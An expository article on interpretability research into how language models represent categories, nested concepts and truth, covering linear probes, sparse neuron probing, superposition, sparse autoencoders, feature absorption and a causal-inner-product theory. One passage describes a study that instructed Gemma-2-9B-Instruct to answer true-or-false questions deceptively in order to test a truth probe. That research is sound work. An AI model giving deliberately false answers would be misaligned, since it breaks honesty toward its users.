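# Categories, hierarchies and truth in the activations of language models

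## Activations, directions and probes

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and its output depends on the text only through them. Developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. Developers don't build in the idea of an animal or the difference between a true sentence and a false one. Models can still handle both, and researchers study the activations to find out how.

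Much of this research concerns semantic categories (such as whether a word names an animal), nested categories (every bird is an animal) and the contrast between true and false statements. The published geometric claims are that a category is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, that the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to "animal", and that a plane separates true statements from false ones. Judging these claims requires some technical background, starting with what an activation is.

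### One sentence through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Given the text "A robin is a", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector of n numbers from a table. n may range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in.

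A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at the final "a" can take up something from "robin". The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. If h is the vector at one position, the layer computes

h_mid = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Since every step is an addition, the vector that leaves the last layer is the starting vector plus every block's contribution.

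Each neuron in the middle of the MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a weighted sum of 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so it outputs 0. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the residual stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

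If one rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no particular meaning, so researchers look for directions in it instead. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason why single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own.

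The last step turns a vector back into words. The model holds an unembedding vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product u · h. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "bird" scores 3, "fish" 1 and "car" 0, and there are no other candidates, they get probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Only differences between scores matter, and the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is simply

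log [P(bird) / P(fish)] = h · (u_bird − u_fish)

In the last layer of the network, a preference between two words is a position along a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theories built on this equivalence hold only for that layer, whereas experiments tend to find the cleanest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has explained why the theories and the experiments differ in this way.

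### Three ways to fit a probe

A concept here is any property people can use to sort texts into those that have it and those that lack it. A direction is a vector w that assigns each activation h one number, w · h, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A linear probe uses a direction and a cut-off, set by b, to predict from w · h + b whether a text has the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as training a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. Training the probe does not change the language model.

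A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that the probe ranks every negative example above every positive one, so flipping the sign of its scores gives a value of 1.

The vector w can be computed in several ways. In what follows, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, and C is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means.

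- Logistic regression sets p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and searches for the w and b that minimise the total of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives.
- Difference of means takes w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with no search at all.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes w = C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which discounts directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway.

These can differ greatly. In a made-up example, activations have two coordinates. The first tracks whether a word names an animal, and the second tracks how often the word appears in children's books. Three animal words lie at (1, −1), (1, 1) and (4, 3), and three non-animal words lie at the negatives of those points, (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−4, −3). The class means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the children's-book coordinate is correlated with naming an animal.

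The difference of means is (4, 2). The covariance matrix C has rows (2, 2) and (2, 8/3), and its inverse has rows (2, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Multiplying the inverse by the difference of means gives the LDA direction, (5, −3). Because a straight line separates these classes perfectly, the logistic regression weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin. The points closest to the boundary determine that separator. Here they are (1, −1), (1, 1) and their mirror images, so the direction is (1, 0).

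| Method | Direction | Angle to first axis | Score of a new animal at (1, 2) | Score of a new animal at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | (1, 0) | 0° | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Difference of means | (4, 2) | +27° | 8 (right) | −2 (wrong) |
| LDA | (5, −3) | −31° | −1 (wrong) | 14 (right) |

All three probes sort the original six words perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But one gives the children's-book feature no weight, another adds it and another subtracts it, and the difference shows only when new words break the old correlation. Logistic regression looks best here because of the particular numbers in this example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the opposite case, in which a second feature's direction overlaps with the concept's. Logistic regression then tilts away to avoid the interference, while the difference of means points the right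 way. This is partly why they prefer the difference of means for truth probes. They also prove that logistic regression and LDA agree, given unlimited data, when both classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

The disagreement also occurs outside toy data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, compared trained probes with contrastive vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of vector were about equally accurate at sorting errors into three types (51.2% and 51.5%, against 34.6% for a random control), but the cosine between them was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 would mean the same direction. A good score therefore doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for a concept.

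### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the text. The hypothesis became popular largely because of word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". On a larger set of such analogies, however, the accuracy of one well-known family of word vectors fell from 75% to under 30%. A strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A weak version, that some concepts are directions, is hard to refute because any counterexample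 can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for each claim. They counted 447 papers in 2025 that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", many of which assume the hypothesis is true to justify a linear method.

### Decoding, use and geometry

"The model represents animals linearly" can mean at least three things: that a probe can read the concept from the activations, that the model uses that information to produce its output, or that the concept's direction has a particular geometric relation to other directions, such as being perpendicular to them. None of these implies the others, and each needs its own kind of test.

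Decoding is the easiest to show. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the concept. The probe must at least be accurate on held-out examples. Even then, it may have learned something that is only correlated with the concept, like the children's books above, so it should also be tested on data where that correlation changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, calls success on familiar data weak decodability and success after such a shift strong decodability. Poorly chosen labels can also make a probe miss information that is present. In a small model of the board game Othello, researchers first tried linear probes for "black or white", which reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "mine or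 yours" reached 99%.

Researchers have to change the activation to test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they run the model on one text and replace the activation at a chosen point with one from another text. If the prediction then changes from "Italy" to "France", the patched activation carried information that affected the prediction. A narrower patch replaces only the component of h along a unit direction v.

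A probe's weights are some guide to what a model uses, but a poor one. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined a truth probe using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries ("features") from a large dictionary. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features made the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when half of the statements were used to rank the features and the other half to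 test them. Features high in both rankings then flipped 12% of the answers, and features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses for nested categories in Qwen3 14B.

Interventions also have weaknesses. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction derived from a limited set of contrasting examples may carry other factors that happened to vary with the concept, and steering then affects those factors too. Ferrando and colleagues caution that crude replacements can take activations outside the range in which the model normally works, and that later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the damage. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output but does not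 establish that the model ordinarily depends on it. Patching with activations from real texts comes closer to testing that.

### What a right angle is worth

Claims about geometry depend on the angles between vectors, and in high dimensions two random vectors are usually nearly orthogonal. If one vector lies along the first axis and another, of length 1, points in a random direction, their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/n on average, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. That standard deviation is 0.71 in two dimensions and about 0.022 for n = 2048, where about 95% of random pairs are within two and a half degrees of a right angle. Finding that two concept vectors are nearly orthogonal is therefore not a discovery by itself, but a cosine of 0.3 at n = 2048 would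 be, because it is nearly fourteen standard deviations from zero.

Even this baseline holds only if the vectors favour no particular direction, and vectors from real models often do. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the vectors for three different types of error had an average cosine of 0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. A fair comparison uses random vectors from the same model, put through the same procedure.

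Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6 and are 53° apart. A network that halved the matching weights downstream would still compute the same thing, leaving aside the normalisation steps in real transformers. The change doubles the first coordinate of any difference between activations, but a probe would have to halve its first weight to give the same output. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that probe weights and activation differences are different kinds of object, and that a cosine between them is meaningful only once the researcher has chosen how to measure angles.

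Whitening, a popular method, multiplies every vector by C^(−1/2), where C is here the covariance matrix of a chosen set of vectors. The whitened set has the same variance in every direction, so a few highly variable coordinates no longer dominate the angles. If C is the within-class covariance from above, projecting the whitened vectors onto the difference of their class means gives exactly the LDA scores. The causal inner product, which Kiho Park and colleagues use for categories, amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors.

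But whitening can create the pattern it is supposed to reveal. Whitening the three corners of any triangle by their own covariance makes the triangle equilateral. In the same way, any n + 1 points in n dimensions that don't all lie in one hyperplane become a regular figure in which every pair, seen from the centre, has a cosine of −1/n. For n = 2048 that is about −0.0005, which is almost exactly a right angle, even if the points are random. A vocabulary has many more words than the vectors have dimensions, so whitened word vectors keep some of their own structure. Only a shuffled control, which assigns the same vectors to words at random and leaves the rest of the analysis unchanged, can show how much of a right angle is due to meaning.

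## What single neurons and learned features respond to

The simplest direction in activation space is a single coordinate, which corresponds to one neuron. If a neuron fired only for animals, researchers could read the category directly from it. A few concepts, such as French text, come close to having a neuron like this. Many others involve several neurons, each of which also fires for unrelated things. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures, but the training has a side effect that particularly affects nested categories.

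### Probing a few neurons at a time

An ordinary linear probe can give weight to every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied such probes to seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are small, old models by now, but the method is still in use. It works like this:

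1. Collect texts with and without the concept, and record every neuron in the middle of one MLP block. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron over the passage.
2. Choose k neurons, for example those whose mean activation differs most between positive and negative texts.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those k neurons alone.
4. Score it on texts that played no part in the first three steps.
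5. Repeat for other values of k and other layers.

The usual score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of texts flagged by the probe that have the concept, and recall R is the share of texts with the concept that are flagged.

Step 2 is the hard one because the three neurons that score highest individually may not form the best set of three, since two of them may carry the same information. A layer of 8,192 neurons has about 92 billion possible sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed the candidates by mean difference, then used an exact search for small k. For larger k, they fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and refitted, going from 256 neurons down to one. A high score at k = 1 means that a single neuron is enough to detect the concept, while a score that climbs only as k grows means that the information is in several neurons.

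Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in ten groups, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. Some of the whole-passage concepts had a neuron that fired almost only in the right context. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. To check that such neurons matter, the researchers fixed them at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, removing one raised it by only 0.2%, so the large model's predictions of French text depend very little on that neuron.

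Even the French neuron fired on French names in English text. A neuron may also respond to something else that is too rare to turn up in a sample, which is hard to rule out, and a label can be wrong even when it scores well. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score much.

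Occupations were the nearest thing in this work to a nested category. The probes for athletes found neurons for particular sports, which fired on many words about the sport as well as on players' names. The supposed hockey neuron seems to have responded to Canada instead. A probe could therefore identify athletes by adding up the activations of football, baseball and basketball neurons, even if the model had no "athlete" neuron. When a k-sparse probe fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 5, the five neurons may each cover different cases, or all five may take part in every case, and we can only tell which by checking which neurons fire together.

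As Gurnee and colleagues expected, larger models had more dedicated neurons on average. Larger models used fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, and about the same number as smaller models for parts of speech and compound words. For some simple properties, they used more. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts.

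### Three concepts in two dimensions

Neurons that fire for several unrelated things are called polysemantic. One reason to expect them is that a model may have more concepts to store than neurons. The model can still store these concepts along directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

Suppose an activation with two coordinates has to represent three concepts: animals, French and computer code. They can be assigned directions 120° apart, a = (1, 0), f = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87). When only the animal concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving only animals. When animals and French are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the three readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts are recovered at half strength.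 When all three are present, the vectors cancel and no concept is recovered. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together, but neither coordinate corresponds to a single concept. The first, for example, goes up for animals and down for both French and code.

Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons, because only one such phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many neurons seemed to detect one of these perfectly, but on a larger body of text they also fired for a great variety of other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the other phrases that activated one of the three mostly did not activate the other two. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input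 weights and strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers, as toy models of superposition predict. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the picture that early layers represent phrases with combinations of many shared neurons, while middle layers can dedicate a neuron to an important context.

### Does the strength of firing matter?

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that a polysemantic neuron might still be readable if it fires weakly for one concept and strongly for another. Their method, NeuronLens, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations for each concept and assigns the concept the range μ ± 2.5σ. To erase the concept, they set the neuron to zero only when its value falls inside that range.

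On news stories in four topics, this lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the target topic by 85 points, about as much as zeroing the same neurons outright (87 points). Accuracy on the other topics fell by 6 points instead of 16, but the average probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct answer on those topics fell further with ranges than without them. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points instead of 66, which is still a large loss.

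The range separates concepts only to a limited extent because their activations can overlap heavily. If the activations for each concept follow a bell curve, as Haider and colleagues find they roughly do, the range covers 98.8% of the target's values. It also covers 69% of the values for another concept with the same spread and a mean two standard deviations away. The "neurons" here are coordinates of a layer's output vector, which have no special status in the residual stream. Many random directions would probably show overlapping bell curves too, so a comparison with such directions is needed to determine whether the ranges show anything specific to neurons.

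Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, asked a similar question about MLP neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL and found a much weaker effect. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation and sorted them by meaning into five clusters, once with the model's own word vectors and once with GPT-4o. Depending on the layer and the method, only 18% to 31% of the neurons they could analyse had significantly different activations across the clusters, compared with 5% expected by chance. The range of activations that one cluster spanned typically contained 4.5 to 5 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. The maximum is 5 for five clusters of equal size, so the clusters' ranges overlapped almost completely. Pichat and colleagues call the relation between activation and meaning "tenuous" and limit it to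 very high activations, where tokens with similar activations were somewhat more alike in meaning.

The two results may not conflict. Haider and colleagues also find heavy overlap in the early layers of GPT-2, with clearer separation only from about the fifth or sixth layer. They compare broad topics of whole texts, while Pichat and colleagues compare tokens that all activate the same neuron.

### How choosing neurons inflates their scores

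Searches like these test thousands of neurons, so some can appear to fit a concept by chance. Suppose 12,000 neurons carry no information about animals, and each is tested on the same 100 positive and 100 negative texts. Each neuron's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the neurons vary independently, the best one will typically reach 0.66. On new texts it falls back to around 0.5, so a neuron has to be evaluated on different texts from those used to select it.

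Selection and grading can still overlap in some ways even when the grading uses fresh texts. A flexible classifier can get a decent score out of badly chosen neurons, so the score depends on the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. Gurnee and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for using exact search. And if one linear probe's weights pick the neurons and another linear probe grades them, that ranking has an advantage over rankings from other methods, because both steps look for the same kind of pattern.

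Chance would produce part of the effect reported in two studies of activation ranges. Pichat and colleagues number each neuron's five clusters from lowest to highest mean activation and report an average gap of 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations between the first and the last. If five random groups of 20 tokens were sorted in the same way, the gap would be about 0.5. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% for more than one concept, and find that positive and negative film reviews share over 60% of their top neurons in GPT-2. Two random selections of that size would share about 30%. But they rank neurons by how strongly they fire, so a neuron that fires strongly on every review counts as polysemantic even if it has nothing to do with sentiment.

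### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that mix many neurons, it makes sense to look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. Its encoder turns an activation a into a code f, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

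Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so apart from the constant b_dec the reconstruction is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature fires. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates, which means that many different codes could reproduce the same activation. Training picks among them by minimising

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

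The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to fire at once.

In the example with three concepts in two dimensions, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions a, f and c and identify each concept correctly whenever it occurs alone. Researchers designed the method for cases like this. The penalty favours codes with few active features, on the assumption that these are the codes people can interpret. The assumption fails for nested concepts, because a specific concept always occurs with its parent, so an accurate code needs at least two active features.

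### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for punctuation marks, for example, may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a lowercase "l". They count the concept "starts with L" as split if a k-sparse probe's F1 score rises by more than 0.03 when it uses two features instead of one. Splitting can be harmless, since someone who wants all the L-words can use both features.

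In absorption, which is more troublesome, the general feature remains but stops firing in cases that have their own specific feature. For example, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else is particular to the word "short", where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation for "snake" is then s, ignoring what is particular to that word, and the activation for "short" is s + t. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

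| | Ideal dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | s | s |
| Direction of feature 2 | t | (s + t)/√2 |
| Code for "snake" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Penalty for "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss for any value of λ, because its loss is 0.59λ lower on every "short" and the same on every other word. The encoder can easily produce its codes. Feature 1 computes ReLU(s·a − t·a), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short", and feature 2 computes ReLU(1.41 t·a). Anyone who looked at examples where feature 1 fires would see only words that start with S and would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

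Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four true concepts along orthogonal directions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. They then found the same thing in real dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. One feature in layer 3 detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but deleting only the part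 of the feature orthogonal to the probe direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the first letter that had moved into the "short" feature.

Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of dictionaries tested, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it only counts cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single specific feature activates in its place. Spelling is a convenient test because everyone agrees on the right answers, but the argument applies just as well to "animal" and "robin".

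Absorption also changes the angle between features. The parent and child features are at right angles in the ideal dictionary and 45° apart in the absorbing one, although the activations are the same. This is because the child feature in the ideal dictionary represents only the step from the parent concept to the child concept, while in the absorbing dictionary it represents the whole child concept, including the parent. The angle between a parent feature and a child feature therefore depends on which solution the training found.

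### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-known attempt at a remedy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide one dictionary into nested parts. The first m₁ features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first m₂ features, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up these reconstruction errors.

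In the example above, suppose the smallest part contains only the feature for "starts with S". If this feature stays off for "short", the smallest part reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the feature fires with strength 1, the error is 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty by 0.59λ but now raises the error by 1, so it reduces the total loss only if λ exceeds about 1.7.

Matryoshka dictionaries also reduce absorption in real models. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 features active per token. The Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, against 0.49 for a standard dictionary, and needed one feature per letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. In a tiny model trained on children's stories,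 a standard dictionary of 1,000 features had a feature for female words that did not activate on the name "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature. The Matryoshka dictionary had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that included the name.

A dictionary can have a low absorption rate on first letters and still not have found a hierarchy of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that Matryoshka dictionaries and other hierarchical designs still learn a list of separate features, without identifying which feature is the parent of which. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the nested design greatly reduces absorption and splitting but leaves some of the problems of sparse autoencoders unsolved.

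In the most thorough test so far, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of autoencoder on the activations of image models. For five of them, they linked parent and child features based on how often one fires when the other does. The sixth had a built-in hierarchy. They then checked on other images whether parents were more general than their children, whether the two fired together, and whether their activations rose and fell together. Even an ordinary autoencoder learned sensible groupings, although most of its hierarchies had only two levels. Some groupings were odd. In a model trained on images with captions, one feature for "pool" was the parent of features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables.

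Matryoshka dictionaries reduced absorption in its familiar form, where the parent is inactive. A "soft" form remained, in which parent and child are both active but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. A yes-or-no measure of absorption would miss it. The design of Bussmann and colleagues, which nests dictionary sizes, mostly learned abstract features, and its supposed children were not reliably more specific than their parents. A variant that nests the number of active features did better and produced hierarchies five or six levels deep. An autoencoder with a hierarchy built into its architecture made parents and children fire together by design, but the hierarchy meant little, and parents were hardly ever more general than their children. Grandien and colleagues suspect that the sparsity requirement itself is the obstacle and suggest that a less sparse dictionary could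 be more useful. It is an open question whether the methods rank the same way on text.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a different method, matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. According to *Tree SAE*, the method recovered a toy hierarchy that Matryoshka dictionaries could not fully reconstruct. This success did not carry over to one of the image models used by Grandien and colleagues, where the method gave an empty graph because its training discourages similar features from firing together.

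Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tried to calculate when a dictionary should represent a family of concepts by its parent alone. They use the word "absorption" for this case, which is nearly the reverse of the one above, since here the specific features disappear into the general one. Suppose k children of the same parent are active at once, and each has a part of its own with length α. If λ is the price of each active feature, coding the children separately costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

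λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 1, the threshold is 2 with two active children and 1.33 with four. The formula gives no finite threshold with one active child, so it doesn't apply to a token that names a single fruit.

To test the idea on a real model, they took families of nouns from WordNet, a hand-built database of "is a kind of" relations, and measured whether the dictionaries of the small model Pythia-160m matched the direction shared by a family better than the directions of its members. They first planned to score individual prompts, but found that family size dominated that score. So they developed a new measure on 50 families, fixed it, and only then applied it to families they had not used. The measure followed the predicted order with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, after correction for family size, and none of 500 sets of families with randomly chosen siblings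 did as well. These checks protect against inflated scores much better than those in most work on features. Adding a family's parent direction made the model more likely to output the parent word, but adding a child's direction did so just as much. This is evidence for a shared family subspace, not for a separate parent feature.

### How features are arranged in space

The decoder gives every feature a direction, so features can also be compared by how close together they lie. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared this closeness with how often features fire in the same stretches of text. At a coarse scale, the two measures agreed far more than they would if the directions were random. Features for mathematics and computer code, for instance, formed a separate region, which the paper calls a "lobe" by analogy with the brain. The features as a whole also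 varied more in some directions than in others. Ranked from largest to smallest, these variances fell off according to a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

Random directions are a weak baseline for such clusters, because splitting and absorption would produce some clustering on their own. Suppose the features for "comma" and "full stop" have each absorbed the direction for punctuation, s, and become (s + t₁)/√2 and (s + t₂)/√2, where t₁ and t₂ are the directions specific to each mark. These features are 60° apart, even if t₁ and t₂ are at right angles and an ideal dictionary would store them that way. Bussmann and colleagues found that the average feature is considerably less similar to its nearest neighbour in a Matryoshka dictionary than in a standard one, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty caused part of the similarity. A cluster of related features could therefore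 reflect how the language model arranges a topic, how the autoencoder reduced the number of active features, or both. Zhang and colleagues also point out that separately trained autoencoders break up the same activations in inconsistent ways. A lobe found in one dictionary should be checked in others before it is treated as a property of the language model.

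## The theory of categories as vectors and nesting as orthogonality

The angle between a parent feature and a child feature in a sparse autoencoder depends on which dictionary the training happens to find. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead derive the angle from how a model turns its final activation into next-word probabilities. They assume that a concept has a linear representation, and conclude from this that a category such as "animal" is a vector with a definite length and that the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to it.

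### Contrasts made of word pairs

The theory builds on an earlier one about two-sided contrasts, such as male and female. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) treat a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They define a contrast by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The contrast has a linear representation if the differences between the paired words' unembedding vectors (u_woman − u_man, u_queen − u_king and so on) all point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ.

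Because log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king), this shared direction works as a probe. The further an activation h lies along it, the more probable the female word in each pair is relative to the male word. Unlike a trained probe, this direction excludes features that are merely correlated with the concept.

Park and colleagues examined 27 contrasts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, including verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, and pairs of languages. For all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words pointed in much more similar directions than differences between random words did. The direction computed from French and Spanish words also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male-female direction did not.

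Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, so that every combination of their values exists. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because no word is the result of both changes.

### The causal inner product

The angle between the directions of two concepts depends on the choice of inner product, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product. Training does not determine M, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ can change the angles but not the predictions.

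Park and colleagues therefore add their own principle that the directions of causally separable concepts should be at right angles. They call an inner product causal if ⟨d₁, d₂⟩ = 0 whenever d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two such concepts.

A contrast normally has two directions, one for reading it from an activation and one for changing it by adding to the activation. For the sex of the next word, the first is u_queen − u_king, and the second is the difference between the activations for "She is the" and "He is the". Park and colleagues prove that the two directions coincide under a causal inner product, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. A list of word pairs is then enough to build a steering vector. When they added the male-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and with a larger multiple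 of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

Nobody can list all separable concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across tokens drawn at random, with every token equally likely. Learning that such a token is French, for example, tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one solution is M = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. Using this M amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors,

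g(y) = C^(−1/2) (u_y − ū)

and then taking ordinary dot products. Here ū is the mean unembedding vector. The final activation h becomes C^(1/2)h, which leaves the predictions unchanged. All vectors below are in these whitened coordinates.

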